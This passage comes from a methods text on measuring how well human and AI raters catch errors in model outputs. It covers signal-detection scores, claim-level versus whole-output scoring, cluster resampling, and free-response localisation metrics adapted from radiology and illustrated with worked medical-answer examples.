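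Raters who learn what share of the outputs is flawed may adjust their cut-off to match. *Represented but misread* (2026) used this effect when testing whether language models could tell AI-written texts from human ones. The models were told that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from AI, which should shift their bias but not their sensitivity. In the set of 200 outputs, 60% are flawed under the any-error rule but only 30% under the major-error rule, so giving raters the wrong figure could lead them to reject too many or too few. Not mentioning a figure is usually simpler.

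### Checking what raters did

Experimenters can test whether raters understand the rule by showing them outputs with the errors already highlighted and explained. Raters then don't have to find the errors, so their verdicts depend only on what they think deserves rejection. If a rater rejects 12 of 20 outputs with a highlighted minor error, they have not understood the major-error rule. The best time for this test is before the main task, when the experimenter can still clarify the instructions.

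In the main task, the experimenter can ask the rater whether each output contains any error and whether they would reject it under the rule. Suppose the rater in the original example approves 45 of the 60 outputs with a minor error, but reports an error in 30 of those 45. The rater noticed most of these errors and chose to tolerate them, which is correct under the major-error rule. If the rater had reported an error in only 3 of the 45, they would have missed most of these errors but still given the right verdict. The analyst can score the first answer under the any-error rule and the second under the major-error rule, so that each score uses the same definition of error as its question.

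Recording why an overseer rejects a response is also useful, because an overseer that is suspicious of everything will reject the bad responses too. In their restaurant experiment, Chen and colleagues counted the rejection of a bad recommendation as a "right-reason hit" if the overseer named the requirement that the restaurant failed.

They also sorted 934 stated reasons for rejecting correct recommendations. Sometimes the overseer could not tell which restaurant a review described. Sometimes it rejected a restaurant because no review confirmed that the restaurant met a requirement, and sometimes it cited real evidence against the restaurant. Two language models classified all the reasons, and two people classified a sample of 103 without knowing which model or experimental condition each reason came from.

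The same method can reveal a mismatch in definitions. If a rater rejects the 15 outputs with a minor error and mostly cites that error, the rater is probably applying the any-error rule. If the rater mostly cites claims that are true, the rejections are ordinary false alarms under the major-error rule. Reasons that a rater writes after reaching a verdict may be incomplete or invented to justify it, so they are best used with the highlighted examples.

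If the analyst discovers the mismatch only after the experiment, they should score the verdicts under the rule the raters received, even if another rule would bring c closer to 0. If the raters received no clear rule, the rejection rates for each level of severity (10%, 25%, 60% and 90% in the example) are more informative than any single value of c.

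## Scoring each claim separately

In claim-level scoring, raters judge every claim, and the analyst compares each verdict with the reference label for that claim. Flagging a wrong claim is a hit, and flagging a sound one is a false alarm. With a threshold for whole outputs, the analyst would instead have to either treat an answer with one wrong claim in ten like an answer with ten wrong claims or ignore the one error.

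### Pooling the claims

The 200 medical answers from the previous section contain 2,000 claims. Eighty answers have no errors, 100 have one each and 20 have six each, so 220 claims are wrong and 1,780 are sound. Suppose the same rater now judges the claims one by one, and flags 70 of the wrong ones and 19 of the sound ones. With small letters for rates at the level of claims,

h = 70/220 = 0.318, f = 19/1,780 = 0.011

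d′ = z(0.318) − z(0.011) = −0.47 + 2.30 = 1.83

c = −½(−0.47 − 2.30) = 1.39

Only 11% of the claims are wrong, and when errors are rare, a sensible rater needs stronger evidence before flagging a claim. A c of 1.39 therefore doesn't suggest extreme leniency here, though it would if half of the claims were wrong. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the c that gives the most correct verdicts is the natural logarithm of the ratio of sound to wrong claims, divided by d′. Here that is ln(1,780/220)/1.83 = 1.14, so this rater is only slightly too lenient.

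Radiologists are often scored in a similar way, because one image can show several problems. *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists* pools 4,500 judgements about whether a particular finding was present on a dental X-ray. The finding was present in 438 cases. The better of two radiologists caught 91.6% of these and wrongly reported a finding in 7.0% of the rest, for a d′ of 2.85. The weakest of three language models caught 75.1% and wrongly reported 12.0%, for a d′ of 1.85.

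Judging every claim takes a long time, but judging a sample may be enough. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge every clause of 120 long summaries. Scores based on a random half of the clauses put the summaries in much the same order as the full scores, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

An analyst who wants only h and f can also sample different proportions of the wrong and sound claims, because each rate uses only one of the two groups. For example, a rater could judge all 220 wrong claims and a random 440 of the sound ones. But a rater who notices how many claims are wrong may start flagging more readily.

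### Why 2,000 claims are not 2,000 independent observations

Claims in the same output share a topic, a style and often a rater. A rater who knows nothing about a drug may miss every error in an answer about it, and one who distrusts an answer's tone may flag several correct claims. The usual standard error formula treats these judgments as independent, which tends to make the estimates look too precise.

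*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes this point about tests that ask a language model several questions about the same passage. A group of scores is worth only one observation if they are perfectly correlated, while each score counts in full if they are uncorrelated. Real data usually fall in between. For groups of equal size m with a correlation of r between members, the variance of an average is 1 + (m − 1)r times what the formula for independent scores gives. With ten claims per output and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times as large, so 2,000 claims are worth about 1,050 independent ones.

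Resampling whole outputs accounts for this without an estimate of r. The analyst draws 200 outputs at random from the original 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time an output is drawn, all its claims and verdicts are included. The analyst then calculates h, f, d′ and c, repeats the procedure a few thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results for each.

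This matters most when a few outputs contain many of the errors. In the medical example, 20 answers contain 120 of the 220 wrong claims, so a rater who knew those topics well would get a misleadingly high h. *Automated model-based lesion tracking in CT* resamples patients instead of tumours for the same reason, since a patient with many tumours could otherwise make the results look more certain than they are.

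The correction can be small. On the dental X-rays, the 95% interval for the share of findings the better radiologist caught was 88.8% to 94.1% with resampling by patient and 89.0% to 94.2% with the ordinary formula. But nobody can know the size of the correction before resampling, which takes almost no effort.

Outputs are not always the right group to resample. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that the choice of group depends on how researchers drew the sample or assigned the treatments, not on correlation alone. If an analyst picked 40 medical topics and then collected five answers about each, it makes more sense to resample topics. If the conclusion is meant to apply to raters in general, the analyst must also account for differences between raters, and three raters are too few for that, however many claims they judge.

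### From claims to a verdict on the whole output

Suppose a rater rejects an output whenever any claim in it looks wrong, and judges each claim independently. An output with n claims, k of them wrong, gets approved only if the rater lets every claim pass. Each wrong claim passes with probability 1 − h and each sound one with probability 1 − f, so

P(reject) = 1 − (1 − h)ᵏ (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This formula derives the false-alarm rate for whole outputs from the number of claims, whereas the formula in the section on planted errors took that rate as given. When k = 0, the rate is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Psychologists who study visual search use the version with k = 1. *Attentional Control via Parallel Target-Templates in Dual-Target Search* uses it to predict how often people report a target among n objects.

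A rater with h = 0.5 and f = 0.01 catches half of the wrong claims and flags one sound claim in 100. For individual claims, this rater's d′ is 2.33 and c is 1.16. The table shows the same rater's results for whole outputs. In each row, F comes from error-free outputs of the same length.

| Claims in output | Wrong claims | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.587 | 0.182 | 1.13 | 0.34 |
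| 20 | 3 | 0.895 | 0.182 | 2.16 | −0.17 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.694 | 0.395 | 0.77 | −0.12 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.922 | 0.395 | 1.69 | −0.58 |

The rater's skill is the same in every row, yet d′ ranges from 0.77 to 2.16. Adding errors to an output raises d′ because the rater has more chances to notice one, while adding sound claims lowers it because each is another chance for a false alarm. If one model writes answers of 20 claims and another writes answers of 50, raters may appear worse at checking the second model's answers even if they check each claim equally well. They will also appear stricter, since c falls as the answers get longer.

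H also rises with length, from 0.587 to 0.694 for outputs with one error, but this is not a real improvement. In the longer outputs, the rater flags the wrong claim in only 72% of rejections (0.5/0.694). In the other 28%, the rater rejects a flawed output solely because of claims that are correct.

For long outputs, avoiding false alarms can matter more than catching errors. Suppose an output has one error in 50 claims, and a rater catches 50% of wrong claims and wrongly flags one sound claim in 100. The rater's d′ for the whole output is 0.77. If the rater catches 70% of wrong claims, d′ rises to 1.17. If the rater still catches 50% but wrongly flags only one sound claim in 500, d′ rises to 1.43.

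Vets face this problem when they test herds. Under a common rule, a herd counts as infected if at least one animal tests positive. *Serological Patterns of Brucellosis, Leptospirosis and Q Fever in Bos indicus Cattle* notes that the chance of correctly clearing a healthy herd under this rule depends only on the test's false-alarm rate and the number of animals tested. *Evaluation of the accuracy of the IDvet serological test for Mycoplasma bovis* examines rules that instead require a minimum share of positive animals, from 1% to 10%.

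A rater could similarly reject an output only when at least two claims look wrong. For outputs with 50 claims, this would cut the example rater's false-alarm rate from 0.395 to 0.089. For outputs with three errors, the hit rate would drop from 0.922 to 0.651, and d′ would be almost unchanged at 1.73. For outputs with a single error, the hit rate would drop from 0.694 to 0.238, and d′ from 0.77 to 0.63. This rule suits tasks where one mistake is tolerable.

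### When raters do not judge claims independently

The formula takes the number of wrong claims as given, so the errors need not occur independently. But it assumes that noticing one error doesn't affect the chance of noticing another, which is often false when one error leads to another. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that got a historical figure's profession wrong and then invented a whole biography to match. A reader who knows the real profession will probably distrust the rest, while other readers may notice none of the errors.

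Suppose three errors in an output of 20 claims are linked so closely that a rater notices either all of them or none, which makes them no easier to catch than a single error. With h still at 0.5, H falls from 0.895 to 0.579 and d′ from 2.16 to 1.11.

Differences between outputs have a similar effect on false alarms. Suppose the rater wrongly flags 5% of sound claims in one-fifth of the outputs, perhaps because their topics are unfamiliar, and none in the others. The average is still 1%, but the false alarms fall in fewer outputs, so for outputs of 20 claims, F is 0.128 instead of 0.182.

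Raters may also stop reading early. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* describes evidence that people looking for a target on a crowded screen tend to give up before they find it. In *Confidence in incomplete visual search*, people found the target less often as the search area grew, but their false-alarm rate did not change detectably. The formula predicts that false alarms rise with the number of items.

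We would expect that pattern if people inspected only part of a large area. Suppose a rater reads the first 20 claims of an answer with 50 and then decides. F stays at 0.182, the same as for an answer with 20 claims. If the answer has one error in a random position, the rater reaches it 40% of the time, so H is 0.4 × 0.587 + 0.6 × 0.182 = 0.344 and d′ is 0.51. If the rater had read the whole answer, d′ would have been 0.77. Text is not a visual display, but an experimenter can plant errors early in some outputs and late in others to check whether raters stop partway.

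If the rater tolerates some errors, h in the formula is the chance that a wrong claim leads to a rejection, which is lower than the chance that the rater notices the error.

### Studies that collected both kinds of judgement

Cecil and Freedman's *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on how the two levels relate. They collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Annotators, who included medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers, first rated each whole answer on a three-point scale. They then judged each section, usually a paragraph or a list item. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers reviewed a section if the annotators disagreed about it or if a language model reported an error that the annotators had missed.

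The overall ratings were only loosely related to the share of sections with errors (the correlation was −0.39, negative because a high rating means an accurate answer). Among answers with at least three sections, most that received the highest possible rating had an error in at least one section, and several had errors in more than half. Among answers with one or two sections where every section was wrong, the most common overall rating was "fully accurate".

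The correlation compares the annotators' overall ratings with the reviewed labels, not with their own verdicts on the sections, so it doesn't show that they contradicted themselves. They also missed most of the errors when judging individual sections, where each annotator caught an average of 21% of the errors that the medical experts confirmed. Of the sections they flagged, 87% contained an error. About 40% of the sections had errors by the experts' labels, so f was roughly 0.02, d′ about 1.2 and c about 1.4. By the fact-checkers' labels, d′ was closer to 0.9.

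When 40% of sections contain errors, a c of about 0.3 gives the most correct verdicts, so these annotators were far too lenient. Part of the gap reflects different definitions of an error. For example, the annotators' instructions did not ask them to verify references, while the medical experts could count a false citation as a minor error. But the experts called 35% of the sections they reviewed seriously wrong at first reading, so the annotators' misses were not all trivial.

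Judging smaller units did not make these annotators agree more. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.16 for whole answers and 0.15 for sections, where 1 is perfect agreement. Krishna and colleagues, however, report a clear benefit from smaller units: three annotators' scores for the same summary had an average standard deviation of 14.0 points out of 100 when they rated the whole summary, and 7.8 when the score was the share of clauses they judged correct. Some of that improvement comes from averaging many yes-or-no verdicts, which smooths out individual slips. For one of the two collections of summaries, the two kinds of judgement also came from different people. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order.

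Overall ratings may differ from verdicts on the parts partly because people average. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) compared existing labels for whole summaries with five language models' verdicts on each sentence. They tested whether the labels followed the any-error rule or were closer to the share of sentences that the source document supported. The share matched better for all five models on two of four benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

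Some of these labels cannot show how people form an overall impression. The largest benchmark, HaluEval, consists of original reference summaries and hallucinated counterparts, so its labels appear to follow from how it was built. In another, 300 of the 1,017 summaries were labelled by applying the any-error rule to error passages that people had marked. More convincing is the manual check, in which Zhang and colleagues reviewed sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled as accurate. They confirmed between 50% and 89% of the errors, depending on the benchmark. Many approved summaries therefore contain errors, but the check does not show whether the annotators overlooked them or decided that they didn't matter.

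The order of the questions may also matter. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had people mark the errors in a translation before giving it an overall score from 0 to 100. These scores produced a ranking of translation systems closer to that of an independent expert evaluation than totals calculated from the same people's marks did. The researchers think that marking the errors first makes the overall score more accurate. But a study of how readily people approve outputs in ordinary use should ask for the overall verdict first, because the closer reading needed to mark errors could change it.

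In Hinterreiter (2026), *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, 214 people clicked on the biased words in short political statements and then rated how biased each statement was. Those who rated a statement as more biased also tended to be better at picking out the words that experts labelled as biased. The final sample excludes 12 other people who rated statements as biased but marked no words. Their hit rate for words would be zero, even if their ratings of whole statements were reasonable.

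Analysts can calculate an overall rating from verdicts on the parts instead of collecting it separately. In *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), three annotators checked AI assistants' responses against lists of criteria. Pairs of annotators agreed on about 90% of the criteria and on 86% of the pass-or-fail results calculated from them. Disagreements about single criteria therefore rarely changed the result.

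Language models sometimes judge an answer more accurately as a whole than claim by claim. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compares the two approaches on answers built to be fully, partly or not at all supported by a reference. On one dataset, four models were 7 to 16 percentage points more accurate when they judged the whole answer at once. The advantage was largest for partly supported answers, at 15 to 33 points. On a second dataset, the advantage was 2 to 7 points and came mainly from unsupported answers. Nobody has shown that this holds for human raters, but it is a reason to test both methods in a pilot.

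### How the size of a claim changes d′

Claim-level scores depend on how finely the analyst divides the text. Suppose a rater flags 50 of 100 wrong claims and 45 of 900 sound ones, so h is 0.50, f is 0.05 and d′ is 1.64. The analyst then splits every sound claim in two, so that "the canal opened in Egypt in 1869" becomes one claim about the place and another about the date. If each false alarm falls on only one of the halves, there are still 45 false alarms but 1,800 sound claims, so f falls to 0.025 and d′ rises to 1.96. If the analyst instead merges the original 900 sound claims into 450 pairs, with no two false alarms in the same pair, f is 0.10 and d′ is 1.28.

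| Sound claims | False alarms | f | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 (merged in pairs) | 45 | 0.100 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 900 | 45 | 0.050 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| 1,800 (split in two) | 45 | 0.025 | 1.96 | 0.98 |

The rater objected to the same things each time, but splitting adds sound claims that the rater did not object to, which lowers the measured false-alarm rate. If the rater objected to both halves whenever a claim looked suspicious, there would be 90 false alarms among 1,800 claims, and d′ would still be 1.64.

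Dividing the text more finely can also reveal errors that people miss in larger units. Zhang and colleagues split sentences from two datasets into an average of about five smaller claims each. One sentence that people had labelled as accurate cited Resolution 20-0386, but the number in the source was 21-0386. The researchers confirmed errors in nine of 20 sentences that had been labelled as accurate but contained a smaller claim flagged by all five models. An analyst who scores whole sentences using the existing labels would count a rater's objection to the wrong resolution number as a false alarm.

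Values of d′ from studies with different units are therefore not comparable. Cecil and Freedman scored sections, Krishna and colleagues scored clauses, and Hinterreiter reports an average d′ of 1.08 for single words. Within a study, scoring every rater and model against claims of the same typical size makes comparisons fairer. Reporting the number of false alarms per output also helps, because that number stays the same when the analyst splits the sound claims.

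### When there is only one verdict per output

Many studies have a label for every claim but only one verdict from the rater on the whole output. Copying that verdict to every claim would count rejecting a ten-claim answer as flagging all ten claims, even if the rater saw only one error.

In the medical example, the rater rejected 8 answers without errors, 15 with one minor error, 24 with one major error and 18 with six errors. These rejected answers contain 147 of the 220 wrong claims (15 + 24 + 18 × 6) and 503 of the 1,780 correct ones (8 × 10 + 15 × 9 + 24 × 9 + 18 × 4).

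h = 147/220 = 0.668, f = 503/1,780 = 0.283

d′ = 0.44 + 0.57 = 1.01

c = −½(0.44 − 0.57) = 0.07

When the rater judged the claims individually, sensitivity (d′) was 1.83 and the criterion (c) was 1.39. Copying the overall verdict to every claim makes this cautious rater, who flagged 19 sound claims, appear to have flagged 503.

The d′ of 1.01 doesn't measure the ability to tell wrong claims from sound ones at all. Among the 60 answers with one minor error, the rater rejected a quarter, and these contain 15 of the 60 wrong claims and 135 of the 540 sound ones. Both rates are 0.25, so d′ is exactly 0. The same is true of any group of outputs with the same share of wrong claims, because rejecting an output always adds wrong and sound claims in the same proportion. A rater who caught half of the errors and one who rejected outputs by tossing a coin would both get 0 within such a group. (If the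 rater rejected all or none of the outputs, d′ would be undefined without a correction, and the usual correction would then produce a meaningless value.)

Any d′ above 0 therefore comes from differences between groups, because the rater more often rejects outputs with a larger share of wrong claims. Response-level scores already measure this more directly. Copying also scores perfect raters unfairly. A rater who rejected all 120 answers with an error and approved the other 80 would have 980 false alarms, one for each sound claim in the rejected answers. With the log-linear correction, d′ would be 2.71 and c would be −1.48, which suggests a strong bias towards rejecting.

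A better approach is to work backwards with the formula that links claims to whole outputs. The rater rejected 10% of the answers with no errors. Each answer has ten claims, so (1 − f)¹⁰ = 0.90 and f = 0.0105. For answers with one minor error, 1 − (1 − h)(1 − f)⁹ = 0.25, so h = 0.175. The same calculation gives h = 0.560 for answers with one major error. So d′ is 1.38 for minor errors and 2.46 for major ones.

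The 20 worst answers can test the formula because the calculation did not use them. If each has two major and four minor errors, the formula predicts that the rater will reject 91% of them, and the rater rejected 90%. The calculated rates also predict that the rater will flag about 69 of the 220 wrong claims and 19 of the 1,780 sound ones. These numbers nearly match the verdicts on individual claims, but only because those verdicts are invented and follow the formula. With real data, a prediction far from the observed rate would suggest that the rater stops reading, tolerates some errors or catches linked errors together.

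The method needs outputs with different numbers of errors, including some with none. If every output had one error in ten claims, the rejection rate couldn't distinguish a rater who catches a quarter of the errors and never flags a sound claim from one who flags about 3% of all claims at random and catches hardly any errors. Both would reject about 25% of outputs.

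## Asking raters to mark where the error is

If raters only approve or reject answers, a rater who rejects a flawed answer because of a correct passage still gets credit for a hit. For example, an answer might give the wrong opening date for the Suez Canal but correctly state that the canal has no locks. A rater who overlooks the date and rejects the answer because of the statement about locks reaches the right verdict only by luck.

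*How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) describes an earlier experiment in which Alcock and Weber asked 13 mathematics students to assess a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two of them had a legitimate mathematical reason. The hit rate is 0.46 if every rejection counts and 0.15 if only the justified ones do.

People may also reject reasoning because they dislike its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who read models' reasoning about moral questions reported more errors when the model's verdict differed from the reference verdict, even in reasoning that contained no errors.

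Such lucky hits make skilled and unskilled raters look more alike. In *The FROC paradigm and visual search*, Dev Chakraborty explains that experts tend to call a diseased patient diseased because they have found the disease, while novices more often do so because they have mistaken something harmless for it. A score based only on the verdict gives both the same credit, so a study needs more raters and images to show that the experts are better.

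### Marks with confidence ratings

Radiologists solve this problem with the free-response method, in which the reader marks every suspicious place in an image and rates their confidence in each mark. The method comes from a 1961 hearing experiment by Egan, Greenberg and Schulman, in which listeners pressed a button whenever they heard a faint tone, without knowing how many tones to expect.

Radiology also has a method much like claim-level scoring, in which the researcher divides the image into regions and the reader rates each one. Free-response marking also tests how well readers search, because they must decide for themselves what deserves attention.

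The analyst compares the marks with the true locations of the lesions (areas of diseased tissue) and calculates two quantities at each confidence threshold. For text, errors take the place of lesions.

lesion localization fraction (LLF) = errors marked at or above the threshold / all errors

non-lesion localization fraction (NLF) = false marks at or above the threshold / all outputs

Despite its name, the NLF is an average number of false marks per output, so it can exceed 1.

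Suppose raters D and E read three flawed answers and three sound ones, mark each suspected error, and rate their confidence in each mark from 1 (a slight suspicion) to 4 (near certainty). The first flawed answer is the one about the Suez Canal, in which D wrongly marks the statement about locks.

| Answer | D's marks on errors | D's false marks | E's marks on errors | E's false marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
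| Flawed, 1 error | missed | 4 | 3 | none |
| Flawed, 2 errors | 2, missed | 3 | 4, 3 | none |
| Flawed, 3 errors | 3, 3, 2 | none | 2, 2, missed | none |
| Sound | | none | | none |
| Sound | | 2 | | 3 |
| Sound | | none | | none |

D marks four of the six errors and makes three false marks in six answers, so D's LLF is 0.67 and NLF is 0.50. E does better on both measures, with an LLF of 0.83 and an NLF of 0.17. But if a single mark counts as rejecting an answer, both raters reject all three flawed answers and one of the three sound ones, so they have the same hit rate, false-alarm rate, d′ and c.

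### Why the area under the first curve misleads

Plotting LLF against NLF at every threshold gives the free-response (FROC) curve. LLF cannot exceed 1, but NLF has no upper limit, so the curve has no fixed right-hand end. D's curve stops at an NLF of 0.50 and E's at 0.17. An analyst cannot extend either curve, because the data do not record which correct passages a rater suspected but did not mark.

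The area under this curve is a poor summary because extra false marks stretch the curve to the right and can add to the area. D's area is 0.11 and E's is 0.06, although E found more errors with fewer false marks. A perfect rater would have an area of 0, since the curve would be a vertical line.

In *Empirical plots from FROC data*, Chakraborty compares this area with the ordinary area under the curve (AUC) for 20 combinations of reader and imaging method. The two are almost unrelated, and the slight trend is negative when it should be positive.

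Software developers often report the LLF at a fixed number of false marks per image (NLF) instead. Two readers can be compared this way only at an NLF that both their curves reach. In one of Chakraborty's simulations, one reader's curve ends at an NLF of 0.83 and the other's at 0.05, so a fair comparison would have to leave out most of the first reader's marks.

### AFROC and its weighted form

The alternative free-response curve, or AFROC, has the same vertical axis, but its horizontal axis is the share of sound outputs with at least one false mark at or above the threshold. Only the highest-rated false mark on each sound output matters, so an output with five false marks counts once. Both axes now run from 0 to 1, and a straight line joins the last observed point to the top right corner.

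The area under this curve is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher rating than any mark on a randomly chosen sound output, with ties counting as half.

An output with many errors still has more influence than an output with one. Chakraborty realised how serious this could be when a researcher asked about bone scans, where one patient may have a few lesions and another a hundred. The weighted AFROC addresses this by giving each error a weight, so that the weights within each output add up to 1. If an output has four equally weighted errors, each gets 0.25. An analyst can give serious errors more weight, but Chakraborty recommends equal weights in *Analyzing FROC data* unless there are strong clinical reasons for others.

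With K₁ sound outputs and K₂ flawed ones, the formula is

weighted AFROC area = Σ w × ψ(x, y) / (K₁ × K₂)

The sum covers every pairing of an error with a sound output. Here w is the error's weight, y is the rating of the mark on that error, and x is the highest rating of any mark on the sound output. The function ψ is 1 if y is greater than x, ½ if they are equal and 0 if y is smaller. A missing mark counts as lower than any rating, and two missing marks count as a tie.

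The highest ratings on D's three sound answers are none, 2 and none. An error that D missed ties with the two unmarked answers and loses to the third, so it scores (½ + 0 + ½)/3 = 0.33. An error rated 2 scores (1 + ½ + 1)/3 = 0.83, and an error rated 3 scores 1. Averaging within each flawed answer, and then across the three, gives

First answer: 0.33

Second answer: (0.83 + 0.33)/2 = 0.58

Third answer: (1 + 1 + 0.83)/3 = 0.94

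D's weighted AFROC area: (0.33 + 0.58 + 0.94)/3 = 0.62

The same steps give E 0.83, 0.92 and 0.56 for the three answers, and 0.77 overall.

| Score | Rater D | Rater E |
|---|---|---|
| Response-level AUC | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| AFROC area | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Weighted AFROC area | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The response-level AUC uses the highest rating on each answer, wherever the mark is. D's score is perfect by this measure because the ratings for the flawed answers (4, 3 and 3) are all higher than any rating for a sound one. But in the first two answers, D gave the highest rating to a passage with no error. The weighted AFROC gives no credit for those marks and ranks E first. Without the weights, D and E tie, because D did best on the answer with half of all the errors.

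D's false marks on flawed outputs neither raise nor lower D's score, because the AFROC counts false marks only on sound outputs. A variant called AFROC1 counts the highest-rated false mark on every output, flawed or sound. Under the weighted form of AFROC1, D scores 0.45 and E scores 0.86.

Chakraborty recommends the weighted AFROC1 when sound cases are scarce. *Extracolonic findings*, a study of low-dose CT scans, used the unweighted version because it had few sound cases. Sound cases are also often scarce among long model outputs if any error makes an output flawed.

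In *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data*, Schultheiss, Schmette and colleagues (2021) planted 370 artificial nodules in 181 chest X-rays, left another 20 X-rays without any, and gave nine radiologists 20 seconds per image. One radiologist found 278 nodules and made 15 false marks, for a weighted AFROC area of 0.87. Another found 281 but made 276 false marks, and scored 0.54. Counting only the nodules they found would have made the two look about equally good.

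### Scores still depend on how readily raters mark

A rater who marks nothing gets a weighted AFROC area of exactly 0.5, because every comparison is a tie, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that the rater is guessing. If answers have ten claims each and a rater marks one claim at random in every answer, always with the same confidence, the expected score is only 0.05. On X-rays, where lesions fill little of the image, a rater who marked at random would score close to 0.

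These scores also fall when a good rater is too cautious. In *FROC vs. wAFROC*, Chakraborty simulated two readers. The second was better at telling lesions from harmless spots but marked only what looked very suspicious.

| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Response-level AUC | 0.750 | 0.745 |
| Weighted AFROC area | 0.573 | 0.674 |
| Response-level AUC, marking every suspicion | 0.751 | 0.883 |
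| Weighted AFROC area, marking every suspicion | 0.561 | 0.778 |

Even with the strict threshold, the better reader scored higher on the weighted AFROC, but slightly lower on the response-level AUC. Caution still lowered the second reader's weighted AFROC by about 0.10 and response-level AUC by about 0.14, so it makes sense to ask raters to mark even faint suspicions and give those marks a low rating.

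Experimenters still need a separate verdict on each output, because the marks alone do not show which answers the rater would approve. It is clearer to calculate d′ from these verdicts and report separately what share of the hits had the right reason than to count only rejections for the right reason as hits. Under the second method, a d′ of 0 would no longer mean guessing. Suppose a rater rejects half of all answers at random and blames one of ten claims at random each time. If every flawed answer has one error, the hit rate would be 0.05 and the false-alarm rate 0.50, so d′ would be −1.64.

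### When radiologists had to recall fewer patients

*Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* (Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, 2019) reported case-level results that differed from its location-level results. Five radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, 20 of which showed cancer, in three sessions at least two months apart. They could recall any number of patients in the first session, at most 30 in the second and at most 20 in the third. They marked and rated suspicious places only in the cases they recalled.

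| Median of five radiologists | No limit | At most 20 recalls | Significant change across sessions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancer cases recalled | 0.80 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Response-level AUC | 0.84 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Share of cancer locations marked | 0.64 | 0.56 | No |
| Free-response score | 0.76 | 0.75 | No |

The researchers suggest that the radiologists could still locate the cancers precisely in the cases they did recall. That may be true, but the individual results suggest that much of the difference came from one radiologist's marking habits. This radiologist often marked a cancer in only one of the two X-ray views, apparently because one mark was enough to recall the patient. They marked 36% of the locations with no limit and 50% with the strictest limit, so their free-response score rose from 0.59 to 0.73. The other four all marked fewer locations under the strictest limit, and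 their free-response scores fell by 0.01 to 0.05. With only five radiologists, a change in how one of them marks cancers can hide a decline among the others.

The fall in AUC is also only weak evidence that the radiologists became worse at recognising cancer. If we calculate d′ and c for each radiologist from the published rates and average them, d′ falls from 1.83 with no limit to 1.67 with the strictest limit, while c rises from −0.04 to 0.76. So the radiologists mainly became more reluctant to recall patients, as the instructions required. That lowered the AUC too, because cases they did not recall had no ratings.

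A wrong verdict can also come with a correct location. In *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (Lewis, Wells and colleagues, 2026), an AI model gave one cancer a score of 0.087, well below the cut-off of 0.2. Yet the model's map of influential regions overlapped the cancer in one view, so it may have responded to the right place.

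### How close a mark must be

In radiology, a mark usually counts as correct if it falls within a set distance of a lesion. Schultheiss and colleagues used 30 pixels, and Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues used 60, enough to cover the largest lesion in their test. For round lesions, Chakraborty suggests accepting a mark if it is within one lesion diameter of the lesion's centre. He also recommends asking an independent expert about doubtful marks, and repeating the analysis with the distance doubled to see whether the conclusions change.

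Distance means less in text, because neighbouring sentences may be about different things. If the analyst has already divided the output into claims, a simple rule is to count a mark as correct if it covers any part of a wrong claim. But a rater could then get credit for every error by highlighting the whole answer. The analyst can prevent that by limiting each mark to one claim, or by counting every correct claim inside a highlighted passage as a false mark.

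People often disagree about where a problem starts. In *RoFT* (2020), crowd workers looked for the sentence where a text switched from human-written to machine-written. Two workers reading the same text chose the same sentence only 18.3% of the time, and the same sentence or adjacent ones 28.4% of the time. These figures include answers from the roughly one quarter of workers who failed an attention check, so careful raters would probably agree more often.

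*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested how well monitors could find the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning. Giving the monitors the answer to the problem raised the share of flawed chains they flagged from about 62% to 84%. The share in which they flagged the first wrong step rose less, from about 26% to 38%. Many of the additional flags came after that step, where the reasoning may already have gone visibly wrong. Counting any flag on a flawed chain as a success would have overstated how often the monitors found the first error.

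Either of two neighbouring steps could often be taken as the first error, so the study also reports results with a tolerance of one step. This tolerance makes lucky hits more likely. If a chain has ten steps and both the error and the flag fall at random, the flag will land on the error 10% of the time and within one step of it 28% of the time. The study therefore compares each result with the score the monitors would have got by flagging the same chains at random steps.

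When raters describe an error in their own words, the matching rule has to allow for paraphrase. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), language models checked answers that contained an altered value. When they reported an error, they cited a relevant source passage 94.0% to 98.5% of the time, but their description of the wrong claim contained the altered value only 71.0% to 83.6% of the time. An automatic search for the exact value would reject many good descriptions.

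A rater may mark the right place for the wrong reason. For example, a rater may highlight the sentence with the wrong opening date but object that the canal is not in Egypt. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether language models notice that a cited document has been replaced by a newer one. It counted the fault as caught only if the model named the right document and gave replacement as the reason. Human raters could give their reason for each mark by choosing from a short list, which would take less time than writing an explanation and make scoring easier.

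### Errors without a single location

A missing fact has no location, so a rater who notices it has nothing to highlight. One solution is to add a box labelled "something important is missing" to every answer, sound or flawed, and treat it as another place to mark. Raters should have to say what is missing, or they could get credit for every omission by ticking the box every time. Leaving omissions out of the test would probably make raters look better than they are, because participants in *Critical or Compliant?* detected omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented content.

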